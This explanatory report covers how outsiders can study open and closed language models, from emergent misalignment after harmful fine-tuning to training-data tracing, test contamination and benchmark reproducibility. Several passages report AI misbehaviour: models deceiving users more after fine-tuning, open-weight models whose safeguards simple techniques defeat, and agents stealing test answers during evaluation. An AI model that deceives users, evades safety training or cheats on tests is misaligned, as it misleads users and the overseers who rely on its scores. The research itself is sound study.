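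A model's design can matter as well. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and compared each model's behaviour before and after. They measured the change as a share of the room left for deterioration:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% after, Δ would be 0.5. Averaged over eight kinds of bad behaviour, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design may explain its low figure. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters did not change most of the parts that pass information between words, so a different method of fine-tuning might have changed the model a lot.

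Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its misalignment, with consistent effects only above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship with size, but the largest model they tested has 70 billion weights, so they couldn't have detected a change above 200 billion. The two studies agree on insecure code, which produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in any of the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested.

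The threshold is still doubtful. Schreiber and Goldstein had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is as large as any model they tested, showed the effect in only one run. But a negative result in a small model does seem to be weak evidence about a large one. A researcher who had tried insecure code only on the seven unaffected models would have found no cause for concern and been wrong about GPT-4o.

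Similar behaviour is the condition outsiders can test most directly, by giving both models the same questions. But a single overall score isn't enough, because an open model could match a closed one's overall rate of misalignment and still be misaligned in a different way. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misalignment on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad behaviour, most often deception.

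Some evidence suggests that explanations and remedies from open models carry over to closed ones. Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early, because OpenAI's service provides no checkpoints. But their results with open models suggested that gentler training might help, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). The gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its coding skill.

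Research inside the companies has produced similar findings. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who could examine the company's own models, attributed emergent misalignment to a bad "persona" that fine-tuning strengthens. Soligo and colleagues, working with open models, found directions in the activations that can be used to increase or reduce the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues group these together as one line of explanation, but add that each rival theory rests on different models, data and code, so nobody has yet been able to test one against another.

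Open and closed models differ far more in tests of their safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the same hacking and biology tasks to closed models and to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, but it refused none of the tasks. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, reported a similar contrast in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In its simulated tests, simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's next model 64% to 100% of the time and never defeated Claude's.

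Closed developers put filters around their models, so comparisons with open models may reflect the filters as much as the weights. An open model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a closed service will do. Measurements of ability are a better guide if the open model is recent enough.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka measures the delay by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Developers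 may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lags longer.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Its estimate for cybersecurity is longer. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), with the current leaders at 171. They warn that some scores depend on only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

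AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the best open model in its own cyber tests in mid-2026. The four-month figure comes from narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks. AISI had estimated six to ten months for earlier open models.

The choice of test affects all such figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, possibly because some open models had seen the public questions in training. If so, the public tests understate the lag.

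For most safety research, the size gap between the models studied and the best open models matters more than the lag of the best open models behind closed ones. Haseeb and Tahir worked with 3 billion weights and Zhang and colleagues with about 32 billion, while the leading open models have hundreds of billions or more. Schreiber and Goldstein observe that researchers had tested each earlier remedy for emergent misalignment on at most two models, none with more than 32 billion weights. Services such as NDIF could help close the size gap if researchers use them to repeat the small-model experiments on the largest models available.

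## Open training data and saved checkpoints

Researchers need a model's training text to find out where it learned an answer, and checkpoints saved during training to find out when. Only the developers of fully open models publish both. These models used to be small, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes six fully open models with up to 375 billion weights, released with 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data.

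### Tracing an answer to the training text

The Allen Institute for AI runs a free tool that searches the training data of its OLMo models for text that appears in a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), in a few seconds.

Reading through that much text for every answer would take too long, so the developers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To look up a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half where the phrase can't be, and repeats with the rest. After about 40 checks, it either finds the phrase or establishes that it isn't there.

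*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The search has five steps:

1. Starting at each word of the answer, the software finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data. It ignores passages that sit inside longer ones. In the Dion answer, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".
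2. Most answers contain many matches, so the software keeps the most distinctive. It multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the training text have a product of one in a million. Three that each make up 0.001% have a product of one in a quadrillion.
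3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and combines matches from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the question and answer as a whole, and shows them beside the answer.

For 98 test conversations the search took 4.46 seconds on average, on a machine with no graphics cards.

A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model copied it. Any biography of Dion would mention Charlemagne, Quebec, so the matching passages may come from several unrelated pages. In another example, an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 American mathematics contest, and the tool found one line of the solution in the training data. The line is a textbook calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, so the model could have remembered it or worked it out.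 A match for the whole solution would be much better evidence of memorisation, and a researcher could then change the numbers in the problem to see whether the model still solves it.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of an answer. Many are about something else, since GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, rated only 63.3% of the top-ranked documents as on topic.

OLMoTrace also misses altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short pieces that many other documents also contain.

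### Checking whether a test leaked

An outsider may suspect that a developer trained its model on a test of 200 dangerous requests, a problem researchers call contamination. Without the training data, the outsider can look for contamination by checking whether the model can recite the test.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 maths problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. This is convincing evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show which documents contained the problems or at which stage of training they appeared.

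A model that can't recite a test may still have trained on it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training the Swiss models with a method that skips some tokens when it updates the weights, so that a model never learns a passage in full. The method suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages the models had seen 128 times. This helps copyright holders, but an auditor who checks only whether such a model can recite a test could wrongly conclude that it hadn't trained on it.

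When training data is open, researchers can search it directly for the test. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this and illustrates it with a question about the Eiffel Tower. The calculation below is a simplified version with made-up weights.

The test question is "What year was the Eiffel Tower constructed?" and the answer is 1889. A training document contains the line "Quiz: what year was the Eiffel Tower built? 1889". The tool cuts the question into overlapping strings of, say, three words, which gives five strings. The document contains all of them except "Eiffel Tower constructed". Rare strings are better evidence of copying than common ones, so the tool gives them more weight:

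overlap = weight of the shared strings / weight of all the question's strings

If the five strings have weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the overlap is 7/10, or 0.7. The answer also matches, so it scores 1. The question counts for 75% of the total score and the answer for 25%, so the document scores 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.775.

An encyclopedia article with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was constructed in 1889" also contains the answer, but it isn't a leak. It shares only the string "the Eiffel Tower", which has a weight of 3, so it scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. The developers set a threshold between such cases and remove documents that score above it. The real tool also reduces the scores of short texts, which are more likely to match by chance.

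Ettinger and colleagues ran the tool on the data for Olmo 3's midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and found entire test sets in it. Some came from Flan, a popular training collection built partly from test questions. To measure the effect, they trained two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each, one with the leaked material and one without.

Scores on some tests, such as the reading test DROP, were substantially lower without the leaks. But GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had leaked completely, and the model trained without it scored higher. The developers of Marin, a fully open project led from Stanford, had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked problems being in a different format from the test. Even a lower score after cleaning doesn't prove that the model had been memorising answers. The cleaning also removed over 60,000 of DROP's practice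 questions, and the lack of practice may explain the lower score.

Reworded questions still go undetected, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) adds that strict settings remove harmless text. Nvidia's developers therefore used a language model to judge possible matches, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The 20,671 examples they removed made up about 0.09% of the data from the later stages of training and matched 6% of the questions in 30 tests. To test the model, they planted over 10,000 altered copies of questions from two tests. The model detected 87.5% of the copies from one test and 79.1% from the other.

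Ettinger and colleagues also checked their data cleaning without relying on text matching. Developers often train a model by rewarding correct answers, but earlier studies had found that Qwen's maths scores rose even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training helping the model recall leaked answers. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Olmo 3 didn't improve with random rewards either, which suggests that few of the test answers remained in its data.

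### When a behaviour appears

In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models designed for studying how training changes a model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Pythia now comes in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained all of them on the Pile in the same order, using 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at each of 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens in total. It saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, ten in the first 512 steps, when models change fastest, and one every 1,000 steps after that.

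The Pythia models differ only in size, so researchers can attribute any other difference between two of them to size or chance. They can also look up which passages a model was trained on at any step. If a passage appeared at step 60,500, they can test how well the model memorized it by comparing the checkpoints from steps 60,000 and 61,000.

van der Wal and colleagues used checkpoints like these to find out when models pick up gender bias. The models began to learn grammatical gender, such as which pronoun fits a name, between steps 100 and 1,000. In the same period they suddenly developed a strong preference for words that refer to men. By step 1,000 a model has completed only 0.7% of its training. Someone with only the finished model could have measured the bias, but not discovered that it appears so early and alongside basic grammar. If this also holds for larger models, better data late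 in training would have to undo the bias, because it would come too late to prevent it. The bias tests are rough, though, and van der Wal and colleagues blame them for much of the variation in the scores.

Researchers need many checkpoints for this kind of work because any one of them may be unusual. Partway through training, the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights dropped by about 28 and 15 percentage points on two tests, then recovered by the next checkpoint. The training loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch, showed nothing unusual. A researcher who tested only the checkpoint with the low scores would have misjudged the model's abilities.

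### What repeated runs add

Pythia has one run of each size, so a researcher can't tell whether a result comes from the data and the model's size or from chance. A run's random seed determines its starting weights and the order of its data. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million weights, nine more times each with different seeds. This added 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints.

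Most runs of the same size reached similar scores. But in two of the ten runs at 410 million weights, training loss spiked and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight. If either had been the only run, researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about models of that size.

Even the runs with similar scores often gave different answers to individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

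κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options, where two guessers agree about 25% of the time, two runs with the same design, documents and settings therefore chose the same option roughly 62.5% of the time. These small models get many answers wrong, and larger ones may agree more. Still, an outsider who retrains a model without some suspicious passages and finds that it refuses different requests should check how much its refusals change with the seed alone before attributing the change to those passages.

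The seed can also affect how a model works inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten runs of a language model that differed only in their seed. In one run, one attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five, although the two models had similar accuracy (99% and 97%). Haseeb and Tahir linked five heads to misaligned answers in a Qwen model, but the same model trained from another seed might have used different ones.

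Repeating large training runs is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips and would cost $2.75 million at market prices. Ten runs would cost over $27 million, which helps explain why later projects have released larger models and more stages of training, but not more repeat runs with different random seeds.

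| Models | Weights | Pretraining runs per size | Checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 1 | 154 per run | The Pile |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10, including Pythia's | 154 per run | The Pile, in a different order for each run |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 1 | From throughout training | Scripts for rebuilding it |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 1 | From every stage | The exact text from every stage |
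| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | 1 | 36 to 70 per model | The pretraining text, and programs for recreating the rest |

Olmo 3 is probably the most useful of these for safety research because its developers also released the data and checkpoints from fine-tuning, when a model learns what to refuse. Apertus covers 1,811 languages. Its developers included synthetic passages in the training data so that researchers could study memorisation and data poisoning. Marin's developers also publish a record of their experiments, including failed ones, which most developers do not report.

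### Why open data disappear

Anyone can search a public dataset for material that shouldn't be there. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion image links with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that over 3,000 entries probably led to images of child sexual abuse, and child-protection organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had flagged.

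Thiel could find the images because LAION had published its list, and nobody outside the company that makes a closed image generator can run the same search on its training data. Withdrawing the list was clearly right, but it left people studying models trained on LAION-5B without an official copy of the data for eight months, and the cleaned version differs slightly from what those models learned from.

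Copyright is the more common reason for taking down open datasets. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser assembled Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, so that independent developers could train on books as large companies did. EleutherAI included it in the Pile. In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 took it down after the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, complained. The book portion of another open dataset, RedPajama, is also no longer available.

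Publishing training data, or even naming it, helps people who want to sue the developer. Meta listed Books3 among the training data for its first Llama model, and authors who sued the company in 2023 cited that disclosure. Meta said much less about the data for Llama 2. Zingg and colleagues observe that legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data, and that some otherwise open developers now publish most of their data but not all. Withholding the rest lets them train on material they have no right to share. Users could also lose access to a model if its developer loses in court.

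Developers have a strong incentive not to publish their training data, because keeping it closed forces legal opponents to find evidence first. Secrecy doesn't fully protect them, since courts can order companies to hand over records. In 2025 Anthropic, whose data are closed, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Websites are increasingly restricting the crawlers that collect training text, often with a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used web dataset. It found that in a single year, sites had restricted about 5% of all the text in C4 and about 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. These restrictions are mostly aimed at AI companies, but they also apply to crawlers for open datasets and academic research.

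Apertus's developers applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively. They used robots.txt files from January 2025 to filter web pages that others had collected in earlier years, removing those whose owners had since opted out. A company with closed data can keep its old copies of such pages, and outsiders can't easily find out.

### Building from openly licensed text

Another response is to use only text that anyone may share. In 2025 Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released *The Common Pile*, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, government documents and old books. Common Corpus, by Langlais and colleagues, contains about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. These collections should be much harder to force offline, but it could still happen because people sometimes put an open licence on work they don't own.

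Licensed text doesn't seem to be much worse for training than unlicensed text, token for token. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion weights on the Common Pile, using 1 trillion tokens for one and 2 trillion for the other. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. But those Llama models date from 2023, and developers now train on far more text. K2-Horizon, a model of similar size, was trained on 22 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Common Corpus contains. To train on that much, developers using only licensed text would have to repeat it many times or find more.

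Respecting opt-outs is a milder restriction and appears to reduce performance less. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compares small models trained with and without the pages whose owners had opted out. General knowledge was almost the same, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the data excluded major publishers.

### What open data still hide

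The simplest limit on auditing open training data is its size. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or over 4 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop more than 30,000 years to read. Researchers therefore have to search for something specific. Searching for 200 known requests is easy compared with searching for problems nobody has thought of, and creating a backdoor may take only a few documents.

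Datasets that consist of web addresses, such as LAION-5B, also change as links break or their content is replaced, so two researchers who download from the same list a year apart will get different data. Even if the data survives, its owner can change the licence. Zingg and colleagues note that this happened with a collection of Finnish news. Including a hash of each file in the list would at least let researchers confirm that a surviving copy matches the original.

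Synthetic training data is harder to audit when it comes from a closed model. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's closed models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to generate worked solutions for Olmo 3's training data. Outsiders can read every solution, but they can't examine the models that generated them or those models' training data. If a mistake or bias in Olmo 3 came from one of these models, outsiders could trace it only as far as the synthetic text.

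The K2-Horizon models depend much more on synthetic text, with about 10 trillion tokens of it in pretraining. Their developers didn't check most of it. They didn't compare the maths solutions with correct answers or run the code. They argue that one wrong token does little harm because the tokens around it are still useful examples. That may be true for the models' general ability, but without those checks, a researcher who traces a wrong answer to the training data may find that the data were wrong.

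For the later stages of training, K2-Horizon's developers provide the programs that generated the data and suggest that others use them to regenerate it. Language models usually produce different text each time, so the new data would resemble the original but not match it. An outsider looking for the 200 dangerous requests would be most interested in these stages, but would have to search text that the model was never trained on.

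## Why the same test gives different scores, and what shared tools fix

Two researchers can download the same weights, ask the model the same questions and publish different scores. The difference may come from chance or from choices that neither of them reported. With a closed model, the developer may also have changed it between the two tests.

### From a question to a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, a question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, might ask how many rolls a baker started with if she sold 12 boxes of 6 and has 5 left. The answer is 77.

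The researcher's program first puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to think step by step. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each library words the prompt differently, and their default *temperatures* differ too. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. Even the two libraries from OpenAI have different defaults, 0.5 and 1.0. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

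The model then writes until it finishes or reaches a length limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only this limit while testing Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. With a limit of 256, which might look reasonable, it scored 51.55% because the program cut off 59.2% of the answers.

Next the program has to find the answer in the text. The model might write, "12 × 6 = 72, and 72 + 5 = 77. She started with 77 rolls, a little over 6 dozen." A rule that takes the last number returns 6, and a rule that looks for a number after a special marker finds nothing, so both would mark a correct answer wrong. Verma scored the same saved set of Qwen's answers with three such rules, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

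The gap can be even wider. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, describes a model that scored 0.3% when its whole answer had to match the expected text and 80.0% when only the beginning had to. In another test, the published code left unreadable answers out of the total. Counting them as errors lowered the scores of nine of ten models, by a median of 55.9 points.

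Safety tests often have no single right answer, so researchers ask another model to judge the responses. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, built a test in which one model plays the user, a second responds and a third grades the conversation. They tried many combinations of models in these roles. The model under test had the largest effect on the score, but the other two also affected it. The smallest judge, with 4 billion weights, gave a pass or only a minor mark to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had graded as serious failures. A developer's count of 196 refusals out of 200 therefore depends partly on who or what decided which answers were refusals.

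### The software that runs the model

Researchers rarely mention the *inference engine*, the program that loads a model's weights and computes its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found 200 such engines. They ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and compared the results with those from a reference engine, keeping the weights, prompts, temperature and hardware the same.

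The biggest difference was for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference engine and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of the gap. It added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and it penalised repeated words, which interferes with long chains of reasoning. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67. The success rate of attempts to get around the same model's safety training also differed by 8.9 points depending on the engine.

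Rankings changed less than scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with the reference engine. The choice of engine therefore matters most when two models have similar scores.

Readers usually can't check which engine a study used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open-weight models themselves. Only 36% of the 2,257 papers without code named the engine. Nearly a third of the usable code repositories did not list the software they depended on.

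Many researchers pay a hosting company to run large models for them, which introduces other errors. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open-weight models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers. One host never received the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed the same on low, medium and high. Problems were worst with newly released models, which are the ones people most want to test. A researcher who relies on a host loses much of the benefit of open weights, because they can no longer see exactly what is running.

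*Agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools, depend on even more software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard set of tools and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Scores also depend on computing resources. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports that scores differed by up to 6 points when Anthropic ran another agent test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, with six different resource allowances, and that Anthropic advised readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. Agents with web access may also find the answers online, and in July 2026 models stole some answers while being tested.

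Developers also change their own methods. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic ran the programming test SWE-bench Verified with reasoning turned off for Claude 4 and turned on for Opus 4.6, and that it averaged over 5 attempts for some models and 25 for others. OpenAI used only 477 of the test's 500 problems. A chart that puts these scores side by side therefore compares models that were tested in different ways.

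Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own and found that most agreed closely, so a gap between scores doesn't mean that developers usually inflate theirs. But GPQA is a short multiple-choice test with few ways to run it differently, so this result is weak evidence that scores on agent tests would also agree.

### How much is chance

Even with identical methods, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If the questions are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, the standard error of a score is

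SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 70% on 500 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 0.0205. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the model's score on a much larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the margin for a score of 77% is about 6 points, which is why Epoch AI couldn't tell whether its different prompts had any effect.

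Comparing two models requires more caution because both scores are uncertain. If each model scores around 70% on its own set of 500 questions, the gap has to be nearly 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can detect smaller gaps if both models answered the same questions and the results for each question are available. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing those results along with the average.

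If a model refuses 196 of 200 requests, or 98%, the margin of error is about 2 points, though the formula is less reliable so close to 100%. If an outside researcher then found that it refused only 150 of 200 new requests, or 75%, the margin would be about 6 points. Chance could not reasonably explain the 23-point gap, but it could still arise because the new requests were harder.

The formula also leaves out errors of method. A bad extraction rule can lower a model's score by 30 points whether the test has 500 questions or 50,000. Repeating the test does reduce another source of variation, the randomness in the model's answers. In the safety test by Gautam and colleagues, the score from a single run with a well-behaved model typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points out of 100. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, partly because those nine were drawn from the same ten.

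### Different answers with the randomness switched off

At a temperature of 0, the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because of how computers add.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. The usual format for scientific work keeps about 16, but writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 in full takes 22, so the computer drops the 0.1. The order of a calculation can therefore change the result:

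(10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ = 0

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 = 0.1

The differences inside a language model are usually far smaller, but the model adds up a huge number of values for each token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so the rest of the answer can also differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a language model's answers to the same prompt can change with how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the engine splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the answers seem to change for no reason. The paper rejects a common explanation, that chips do many calculations at once and add the results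 in whatever order they finish. For the calculations that language models use to produce answers, repeating one on the same chip with the same inputs gives the same result every time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

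The company then rewrote the calculations so that the engine adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten version was slower. On a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better version of one component. The developers of SGLang, another popular engine, have since added a deterministic mode based on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

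The fix holds only for one kind of chip and one version of the software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of chips can also change the answers, especially for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over their long answers.

A researcher checking a developer's published record wants identical answers, because any mismatch would then mean a real difference. But a researcher studying how a model usually behaves learns more from many varied answers than from one repeated answer. Answers that are worded differently can also get the same score, since both of the birthplaces above are correct.

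### When the model changes or disappears

A researcher with a downloaded model can in principle control all of this, but with a closed model only the developer can. If a closed model's refusal rate drops from 98% to 90% in a month, an outsider can't tell whether the developer changed the weights, the hidden instructions, the filters or the engine.

Developers also retire models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a code-writing model that many published studies had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access. In July 2025 it removed GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers, less than five months after releasing it. Peer review often takes longer than that, so a study of GPT-4.5 could have become impossible to repeat before it was published.

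Some services offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same, but outside researchers can't repeat tests on them once the company withdraws them. Pape and colleagues advise anyone testing a hosted model to record the date, the exact model name, every setting and any version code the service returns, and to repeat important tests. They also ask companies to include a version code with every answer, so that users can at least see when something has changed.

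### What shared tools standardise

Researchers can avoid many of these differences by using the same testing software. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is a free library of benchmarks. Each has a file that specifies the questions, the prompt, the extraction rule and the scoring method, so a researcher only has to name the benchmark and the model. HELM, from Stanford University, runs many models through the same tests, measures things like bias and robustness as well as accuracy, and publishes the prompts and answers.

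Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is better suited to testing agents. It divides a test into a dataset, a *solver* (the steps and tools the model uses) and a *scorer*, so a researcher can change only the model or only the scorer. It also logs every message. Epoch AI uses Inspect and, for several of its tests, publishes code very close to what it runs.

The logs may be the most valuable part. Verma could compare three extraction rules because the answers were saved, and anyone with a developer's saved answers could do the same without access to the model. An outsider could read the 196 responses that a developer counted as refusals and check whether they were refusals. This would audit a closed model's score, though the outsider would have to trust that the developer hadn't edited the log.

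To make a result reproducible, researchers have to report the tool's version, the benchmark's version and any settings they changed, as well as the tool's name. EleutherAI's library, for example, is one of the four with different GPQA prompts, and it includes several versions of the test. Users also still choose the engine, chips and judge themselves. If a popular tool has a faulty extraction rule, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong score, and the matching results can look like confirmation.

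### What leaderboards distort

A public leaderboard avoids some of these problems by having one organisation test every model. Chatbot Arena, the best known, has no fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the probability that model A beats model B from the difference between their scores:

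P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time. A lead of 17 points means about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had an interest in the outcome because its own models were on the leaderboard. The paper found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

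Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions tested are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies with the same margin of error, the highest score would average about 20 points above the true score. Real versions differ in quality, so part of a company's gain comes from finding a better model, which is a fair reason to test. The paper is inconsistent about the total gain in its simulations, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

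Companies also get data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A model may therefore rank high because its developer has learned what the site's visitors like.

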